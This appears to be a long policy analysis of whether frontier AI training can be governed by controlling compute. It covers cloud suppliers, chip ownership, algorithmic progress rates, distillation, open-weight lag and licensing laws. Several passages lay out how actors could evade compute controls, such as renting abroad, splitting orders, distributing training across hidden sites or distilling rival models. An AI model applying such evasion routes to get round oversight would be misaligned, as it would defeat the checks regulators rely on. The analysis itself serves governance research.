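The closer a supplier is to the AI developer in the supply chain, the faster its refusal to sell takes effect. If ASML stops selling machines to a chipmaker, the chipmaker's existing factories continue to produce chips, and the effect on AI training may take years to appear. A cloud company, however, can disconnect a customer within minutes. Controls early in the supply chain are therefore useful for deciding which countries will have large amounts of compute in several years, while control of cloud access is useful for stopping a particular training run.

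### Making, owning and using chips

Different companies often make AI chips, own them and train models on them. TSMC may manufacture a chip that Nvidia designed, Microsoft bought and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence ranges, how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025.

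| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | Range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

Together the five used about 6 million H100-equivalents, while manufacturers had sold around 20 million. Some of those chips were not yet installed, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half of the compute in operation. Much of the rest probably runs open-weight models, smaller developers' workloads, or the systems that select social media posts and advertisements.

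These figures weaken the claim that compute is scarce. A run on 39,000 H100s uses only about 0.2 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents, so to rule out a secret run of that size an authority would have to account for nearly every AI chip in the world. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is enough for some 25 such runs at once. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Demand for compute does exceed supply, and few companies can afford tens of thousands of chips, but the world has far more compute than a handful of frontier runs would need.

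Developers that rent their hardware are much easier to control. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so either could lose the ability to train without anyone seizing chips. A developer that was cut off by its provider would struggle to replace the capacity. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents are about 6 per cent of all those sold, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

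A developer's supplier of computing power may also be its competitor. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its DeepMind division builds rival models. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Such arrangements would help a government, because it could restrain two of the leading developers by giving orders to half a dozen suppliers. A supplier could also use its position to weaken a rival, within the limits of its contracts.

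AI developers that rent computing power can reduce this exposure by using more cloud providers, as OpenAI did when it signed agreements with Google and Amazon, or by buying chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. With its own chips, Anthropic would not have to rent from a cloud provider, but it would still depend on the companies that design and manufacture the next generation of chips.

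### Harder cases

The same chips can train a model and run it. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference and the rest for research and training. If it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents serving customers, a secret training run on 39,000 of them would have used less than 5 per cent, so nobody could have told from a count of its chips whether it was training.

A regulator would have some other clues to whether a customer is training a model, such as how long the customer uses the chips and how they are connected. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training chips must exchange data constantly, whereas copies of a finished model can run on small, separate groups of chips. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear because it is mostly inference.

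*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments can be confident nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI only if they locate nearly all AI chips and verify that the chips are being used for something else. If nobody trusts the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. This would also stop any useful work the chips were doing.

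A ban on selling chips to a foreign company does not stop it from renting them by the hour, because it never takes possession of them. The cloud company that rents them out could stop it by refusing the order. The example run takes about 84 million chip-hours and costs over $100 million, which is hard to mistake for an ordinary order. If cloud companies had to identify customers who rent on this scale, as banks identify theirs, a government could deny the foreign company access without collecting information on small users.

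The company might split the order among subsidiaries and several cloud providers, but it would then have to train across data centres linked by slower connections. It could also rent in a country that requires no such checks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends checks on cloud customers as one of several layers of control, because evading all the layers is harder than evading one. It warns that if countries act separately, people will use the gaps between their rules to evade the controls.

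Google trains in its own data centres, so no cloud provider can refuse to rent it computing power, and it also designs most of its own chips. If TSMC stopped supplying Google tomorrow, Google would still have enough computing power for more than a hundred runs of the size described above. The data centres are easy to find, but only law and inspection could stop Google from using them for training.

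Denying such a company new chips would still weaken it fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company that began that year with 9 per cent of the total and received no more chips would have ended it with 3 per cent. This supports the claim in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, at least for anyone who wants to keep up with the leaders. The growth in supply helps less if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, because old chips still work. Barnett thinks that governments might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming, and that new production is much easier to track than chips already sold.

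Controlling compute fails almost entirely with small, specialised models. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than any person can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. About 32 H100s could train it in 90 days, for $100,000 to $200,000 at the same rental prices. If someone could build a model for designing dangerous pathogens with so little compute, an authority would have to monitor thousands of harmless laboratories to find it. Premise 4 concerns only frontier models, so this case does not contradict it. But even if a government's limits on frontier training worked perfectly, it would need other defences against specialised models, such as controls on biological materials.

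### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of control often compare chips with uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy. The comparison is relevant here because both technologies depend on a physical input. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) points out that nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, or an advanced AI model without advanced chips, and that few actors can obtain these materials or chips on an industrial scale.

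Sastry and colleagues compare producing AI models to producing enriched uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into fuel or, with further enrichment, material for weapons. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which data centres use to train models of lower or higher capability. In their comparison, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it does the processing and is not used up.

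Nuclear inspectors track material at every stage, and a registry could track chips in the same way. The supply of chips may even be easier to monitor. Each item that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while several steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the nuclear system for the absence of nuclear terrorism since 1945, though they acknowledge that North Korea still built weapons, partly through illegal supply networks.

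Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Uranium is radioactive, which helps border officials detect it and inspectors identify it, but chips give off no such signal. Uranium also has few uses, and inspectors can watch an enrichment plant without monitoring the people who use the electricity generated from its uranium. Chips have so many legitimate uses that inspectors may need to know what each large customer is computing.

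The greatest difference from nuclear control is that anyone who has a model's weights no longer needs the tens of thousands of chips that trained it, while building a bomb from plans still takes nuclear material. Limits on training therefore need both conditions on what developers may publish and protection against theft of the weights.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison. It argues that no input to AI can be withheld as effectively as enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips and the dominance of a few suppliers is temporary. This overstates how hard control is at present. Epoch AI considers smuggling significant but unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to substantially close the gap between Chinese and American companies. The commentary's stronger objection is that even an old nuclear weapon transforms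 a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. An authority would have to set a performance threshold, and a model just below it would be almost as useful as one just above.

Nuclear inspectors also estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar figure for AI is the size of a training run divided by the useful speed of the available chips. For the example run, that is nearly a year with 10,000 H100s and about 35 days with 100,000. An inspector who knew how many chips a state had could estimate the warning time. But a given capability takes less compute as algorithms improve, much as the bomb in Toner's picture needs less uranium each year. A stock of chips too small to train a dangerous model one year could therefore be large enough a few years later.

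## How long frontier training will depend on scarce compute

Premise 5 is that frontier training will stay out of most actors' reach until limits on it have served their purpose. Whether this is true depends on what an actor wants to build. A newcomer that wants to match the best model has to keep up with developers whose spending rises every year, but one that wants a fixed dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through the design of a pathogen, only has to wait until the cost falls within its budget. Scarce compute could therefore keep most actors from the frontier for a long time but from a fixed capability for only a few years.

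### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips improve and algorithms become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power AI chips deliver per dollar has doubled about every two years. More efficient algorithms yield more capability from the same amount of training compute. Training a program to classify 93 per cent of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

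Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of this trend. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets better performance for the same money.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $200 million to train. A leading developer can spend that much on each model, a mid-sized company $20 million and a university group $200,000. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year and chips improve at the usual rate, the cost of the capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The company can then afford it after 1.6 years and the university group after 4.8 years. By then, the leading developer's $200 million buys what $200 billion would have bought at the start, so it is still far ahead, but all three can train a model with the dangerous capability.

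In practice, leaders also increase their budgets. Pilz and colleagues put the training cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and that of GPT-4 at up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders keep more of their discoveries secret, too. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Secrecy slows the access effect for outsiders, who have to rediscover a method or hire someone who knows it.

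### How fast the requirement falls

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log F / log r years to fall by a factor of F. Published central estimates of r run from about 3 to 60. The table applies four of these estimates to the example above. Its last column shows how long it would take before a developer with 1,000 hidden H100s could match, in 90 days, a run that now needs 39,000.

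| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hundredfold fall | $20 million is enough | $200,000 is enough | 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |

At the lowest rate, a government that kept large clusters from the wrong people would gain several years to prepare. At the highest rate, it would gain about one year, and any legal threshold stated in FLOP would soon be out of date.

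The estimate of 3, which covers only pretraining, comes from 2024 work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside a guess by Amodei of about 4 and a calculation of about 3 from the falling prices of open models.

The estimate of 60 comes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The weighted average across levels is 57-fold, which the title rounds up, and the median is 16-fold. For the following year, the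 post forecasts a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

The results for single levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is fragile. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that the high figure came from two models known for wasting compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because almost any successor looks efficient beside them. Excluding them lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

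The choice of starting model can still change the estimated rate a great deal. According to Epoch AI's table of models, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as much, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4 instead gives a fall of about 3,000-fold a year. Grok 4 took a speculative 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 beat it just under seven months later with a ninetieth of the compute. The faster rate mainly reflects how inefficient Grok 4 was.

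After reviewing the estimates, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The essay describes the evidence as shoddy. Developers seldom publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and there is almost no public data on post-training compute.

The low and high estimates partly measure different things. For a fixed dangerous capability, the rate that matters is how fast followers catch up, and a figure based on pretraining alone is probably too low. But followers caught up quickly partly because they could learn from existing stronger models. If a limit on training kept anyone from building stronger models, followers would lose that help.

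### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes saved less than half the compute, and together they made training less than ten times as efficient.

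Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now standard, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, which took larger models. This advantage grew with scale, reaching about 350-fold when they extended the trend to the compute of notable models in 2023. In total they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from two changes that help large runs most, the transformer and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

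If this is right, the access effect is weaker for small actors than the usual estimates suggest. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. The finding is less reassuring about a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute, because it still trains at a scale where the gains from algorithms are large.

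However, the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to runs thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of better data, which may be the main source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found that improvements in public training text contributed more than improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 over a similar period, though they caution against a naive reading of the result. Anyone can download carefully filtered public text, so gains from data may spread more evenly than gains from scale.

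Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that restrictions on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers test ideas in large experiments, and some of the best ideas look unremarkable at small scale. The rates in the table come from years when the largest runs grew without restriction, so they probably overstate how fast the compute requirement would fall under an enforced limit. But methods that developers had already discovered would keep spreading.

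### Reaching the moving frontier

The evidence that compute decides who leads is stronger. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical regression to divide the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, among four possible causes: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's skill, and factors specific to each model.

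For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Over the period, advances shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. The most efficient developers, helped by methods of their own, got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did, but this advantage appeared mainly in small, cheap models.

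Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found a large access effect. The compute needed to score 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Over roughly two years, that is about 7-fold and 90-fold a year, a range almost as wide as that of the published estimates. Models had passed this low mark by January 2023, so these rates may not apply to harder capabilities. The data also end before developers moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning.

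A developer might make up for a shortage of compute with better ideas, its own or copied. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers this for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies with less compute could invent better methods, but the leaders can pay more for researchers and run more experiments. They could also copy the leaders' methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. But a copier still has to work out the details and complete its own training run, which might take three months, and the leaders can copy its ideas in return.

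Epoch AI concludes that such companies probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage, though the evidence is limited. It thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to narrow the compute gap much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's own chip production. It considers the outcome after that uncertain. Leading developers might also pull further ahead by running more copies of better AI systems to do their research. So for the frontier itself, premise 5 looks sound for at least a few years.

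### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually fade however much they spend. Their reasoning starts from a scaling law, which gives the loss (L) of a well-designed model trained with compute C:

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The rest shrinks more and more slowly as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold a year for both, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

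If the leader and the small developer both start with $1,000, the leader's advantage in loss grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the leader's loss can barely fall any further while the small developer's is still falling. With the exponent of an older scaling law, the advantage peaks after about ten years instead.

The argument depends on whether loss measures the capabilities that matter. Two models that differ little in predicting ordinary text may differ greatly in their ability to design a molecule. The scaling law also assumes that developers train on a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can acquire skills that people lack. Their data on performance at a fixed model size were inconclusive, with the gap either constant or growing.

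Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the question with two colleagues in July 2026, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that the answer depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has a maximum, the gap between the two developers tends to shrink, because both eventually get close to that maximum. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, and log log C itself grows extremely slowly. When performance grows in proportion to log C, as it does on some indices of general capability, the gap widens by the same amount every year.

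Two models can score almost the same on a test of single steps but differ widely on long tasks. Suppose a leading developer's model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong and a small developer's model gets 2 per cent wrong. They score 99 and 98 per cent on the test, but on a task with 100 steps that must all be right, the leader's model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the small developer's model 13 per cent. If both error rates fall to a tenth of these levels, the test scores are almost identical, but the leader's model still succeeds nearly three times as often on tasks of 1,000 steps.

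Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the best useful performance will spread to many actors when the measure people care about has a maximum, but will stay with a few rich ones when it is unbounded. A fixed dangerous capability is bounded, because once a model can give working instructions for a weapon, a better model adds little. The power to outwit other AI systems and the people defending against them has no obvious maximum. Scarce compute therefore gives longer protection against a small developer's unaligned system that has to overpower stronger systems than against a model that only has to help with one terrible task.

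### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models show how quickly capabilities have spread. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months. That was slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which follows the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). No single benchmark covers both weak and strong models, so the method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark from all known scores together. A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark when C equals D, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases relative to D. Two models can then be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

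For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The four-month lag is the average time back to that date. The word "significantly" allows for the index's error margins. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

A benchmark gap of this kind leaves out several factors, most of which make the true lag longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better at programming than the index predicted and worse at a task involving images. An open model could therefore match a closed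 one on average but still lack a particular dangerous skill, or it could gain that skill earlier than the average gap suggests.

The lag is also a poor guide to how much compute a follower needs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the example run, but it would still occupy about 1,900 H100s for 90 days. The final run is also usually a small part of a developer's total compute. The models that trail by four months come from well-equipped companies, so their success is no evidence that a university group could do the same.

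### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model, or teacher, many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student learns from worked solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

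The savings are smaller for broad capability. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and much more if the developer wants only a narrow skill. The teacher's abilities also fade as the student gets smaller. DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into smaller models built by Alibaba gave these scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a set of easier mathematics problems (MATH) and a test of advanced science (GPQA):

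| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation has become a dispute between governments. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

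China defends distillation as a standard technique, and its officials said so in talks with the United States in July, before the public accusation, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate fits their view better, since a several-fold saving would help a great deal but wouldn't close a tenfold gap. Epoch AI also notes that models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of task.

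Distillation still requires a large training run, because somebody has to train the teacher model. Figures for a student model's training compute normally leave out the teacher's, which makes progress in efficiency look faster than it is. If a limit held every developer below some level of capability, distillation would let developers reach that level with less compute but would not take anyone beyond it. If a few developers had permission to go further, their customers could distil the models they sold. The permitted developers could prevent this by keeping their strongest models private or choosing their customers, but they would lose sales and fewer people would benefit.

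### More computation for each answer

A developer can also get more out of a modest model by letting it work longer on each question. In their paper on algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But each further step up in benchmark scores tends to require several times as many tokens as the last.

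In the simplest model of the trade-off, which Gundlach and colleagues use in their work on small budgets, a developer can halve its training compute by doubling the compute it uses for each answer. A developer with only a tenth of the compute for the example run would save about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on training but use 2 × 10^16 FLOP on an answer that would otherwise take 2 × 10^15. A company with a popular product would use up the saving after 6 billion answers. A criminal group that needed a million answers would use only 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP extra, about what six H100s can do in 90 days.

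Extra inference compute therefore weakens control over training most for users who need few answers and value them highly. It reduces the size of the training run needed for a given result, but some training is still necessary because a weak base model gains little from longer reasoning. It also moves part of the computation from one big run to ordinary-looking use of a finished model, which is harder for an authority to recognise. An authority that measured only training compute would underestimate what a model could do with more inference.

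### Training at several sites

Developers normally put the chips for a large run close together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If a developer could spread the same run over distant sites, each site would be smaller and easier to hide. The connections between sites make this difficult. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites then average their changes.

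Suppose ten sites share the example run, with 3,900 H100s each. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If the run has 500,000 steps of 40 million tokens, the chips need only about 16 seconds to compute each step. Averaging the parameters across sites after every step would stretch the run from 90 days to nearly three years. If the sites average only after every hundred steps, the exchanges add about 10 per cent, and the run takes 99 days.

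Because the sites exchange results so rarely, their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the developer may need more compute to train an equally good model. These figures are for an idealised case, and real sites would also have to cope with breakdowns and chips of different speeds.

A developer that distributes a large training run across smaller sites doesn't need a large data centre, but it still has to obtain 39,000 H100s or their equivalent, and probably somewhat more. Each site would draw about 5 megawatts, as many ordinary buildings and factories do, rather than 54, so an authority looking for the chips would learn less from satellite images and power bills. Records of who bought the chips would matter more, which fits the observation in Barnett's *The Closing Window* that new chips are easier to track than those already sold.

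### Publishing the weights

Releasing a model's weights spreads a capability faster than any improvement in training, because people who download the model don't need to train their own. Someone who steals the weights also avoids training. One large training run is still necessary, but if the weights are released, that run is enough for everybody.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that small open models are often tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

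Companies decide whether to publish their models, and those decisions can change. Epoch AI's article on developers with little compute describes Meta's shifts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued for open release in 2024, but the company moved away from it and then said it would eventually publish versions of its next models. Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed, while Baidu became more open after DeepSeek's success. Part of the four-month lag therefore reflects business strategy and government policy, and the lag could lengthen or disappear without any change in the technology.

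For a small actor, these decisions matter more than the exact rate of algorithmic progress. Even if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the university group with $200,000 would have to wait about a year and a half to train a model with the dangerous capability. If open-weight developers stayed four months behind and published a model with that capability, the group could download it more than a year sooner.

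## Rules that decide who may train

Only a rule that applies before or during training can prevent an unaligned system from being created, although release is the obvious stage to regulate because published models are easy to copy. No law in force in Europe or the United States includes such a rule, and only two of the main American proposals of 2026 would.

### Six forms of control

The mildest form of control is a reporting duty. Developers of models above a certain size must tell a public authority what they are training and the results of their tests. The authority gains information it would need for stricter rules, but it cannot stop anyone from training a model.

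Safety duties go further and require a developer to take precautions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting the weights from theft. A narrow example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers would break the law if they ignored this duty, but they would not need anyone's consent to start training.

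Permission to release works like the approval of medicines. A company may build what it likes but needs official approval before it sells or publishes the result. A training licence requires that approval before the training run begins. A cap forbids all runs above a certain size. The most drastic option is a single authorised project, with a ban on frontier training everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a project in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would belong to its member states and be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

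| Form of control | Who has to comply | When it applies | Effect on an unaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers above a threshold | Before, during or after training | Stops neither training nor sale |
| Safety duties | Developers above a threshold | Throughout, with penalties afterwards | May make one less likely |
| Permission to release | Developers with a finished model | Before sale or publication | Can stop sale but not training |
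| Training licence | Anyone planning a large run | Before training | Stops training by applicants who are refused |
| Cap | Everyone | Before training | Stops training above the cap |
| Single authorised project | Everyone outside the project | Before training | Stops training everywhere but in the project |

The choice of rule greatly affects the risk from the six invented developers considered earlier, five careful and one careless. If all six train, the risk of at least one failure is 42 per cent. Requiring permission only for release does not lower that risk if an unaligned system does its damage before release. Requiring a licence to train lowers it to 23 per cent if the careless developer cannot get one. Allowing only one careful developer to train lowers it to 5 per cent, but if the authority gives the monopoly to the careless developer, the risk is 25 per cent, higher than with five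 careful competitors.

Governments can combine these forms. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages, each of which could have its own licence. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Smith argues that rules on deployment alone miss dangers that arise earlier. If a data centre has poor security, for example, a rival state could steal the model before any regulator had looked at it.

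A licence to deploy can still influence training if it comes with conditions on how the developer trained the model. A company that wants to sell its model then has to meet those conditions from the start. They do not affect a company that keeps its model for internal use, or a state that never meant to sell one.

Licensing is limited by how well models can be tested. Smith wanted developers to evaluate models at regular intervals during training, but said the science of evaluation was in its infancy, with even leading companies discovering new abilities after release. This problem is worse for a training licence, because the authority must decide before there is a model to test. It has to judge the applicant's security, staff, plans and record instead.

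### The law in force

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. About 3,200 H100s could do that in 90 days. The developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

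These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nearly all of these powers concern the sale of models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it gives the Commission no clear way to forbid a training run.

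In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, describe each new frontier model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

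New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature agreed on a version closer to California's law. Illinois now has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They therefore belong in the first two rows of the table, and under them a company may train any model it likes if it publishes a safety framework and follows it, even if the framework is poor.

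The federal government briefly imposed its own reporting duty. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, along with the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, also had to report them. The order did not require anyone to seek permission. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes.

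### What the White House requires

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. The order Trump signed in June only asks developers to share models voluntarily before release, with a 30-day limit. NYU Stern points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models.

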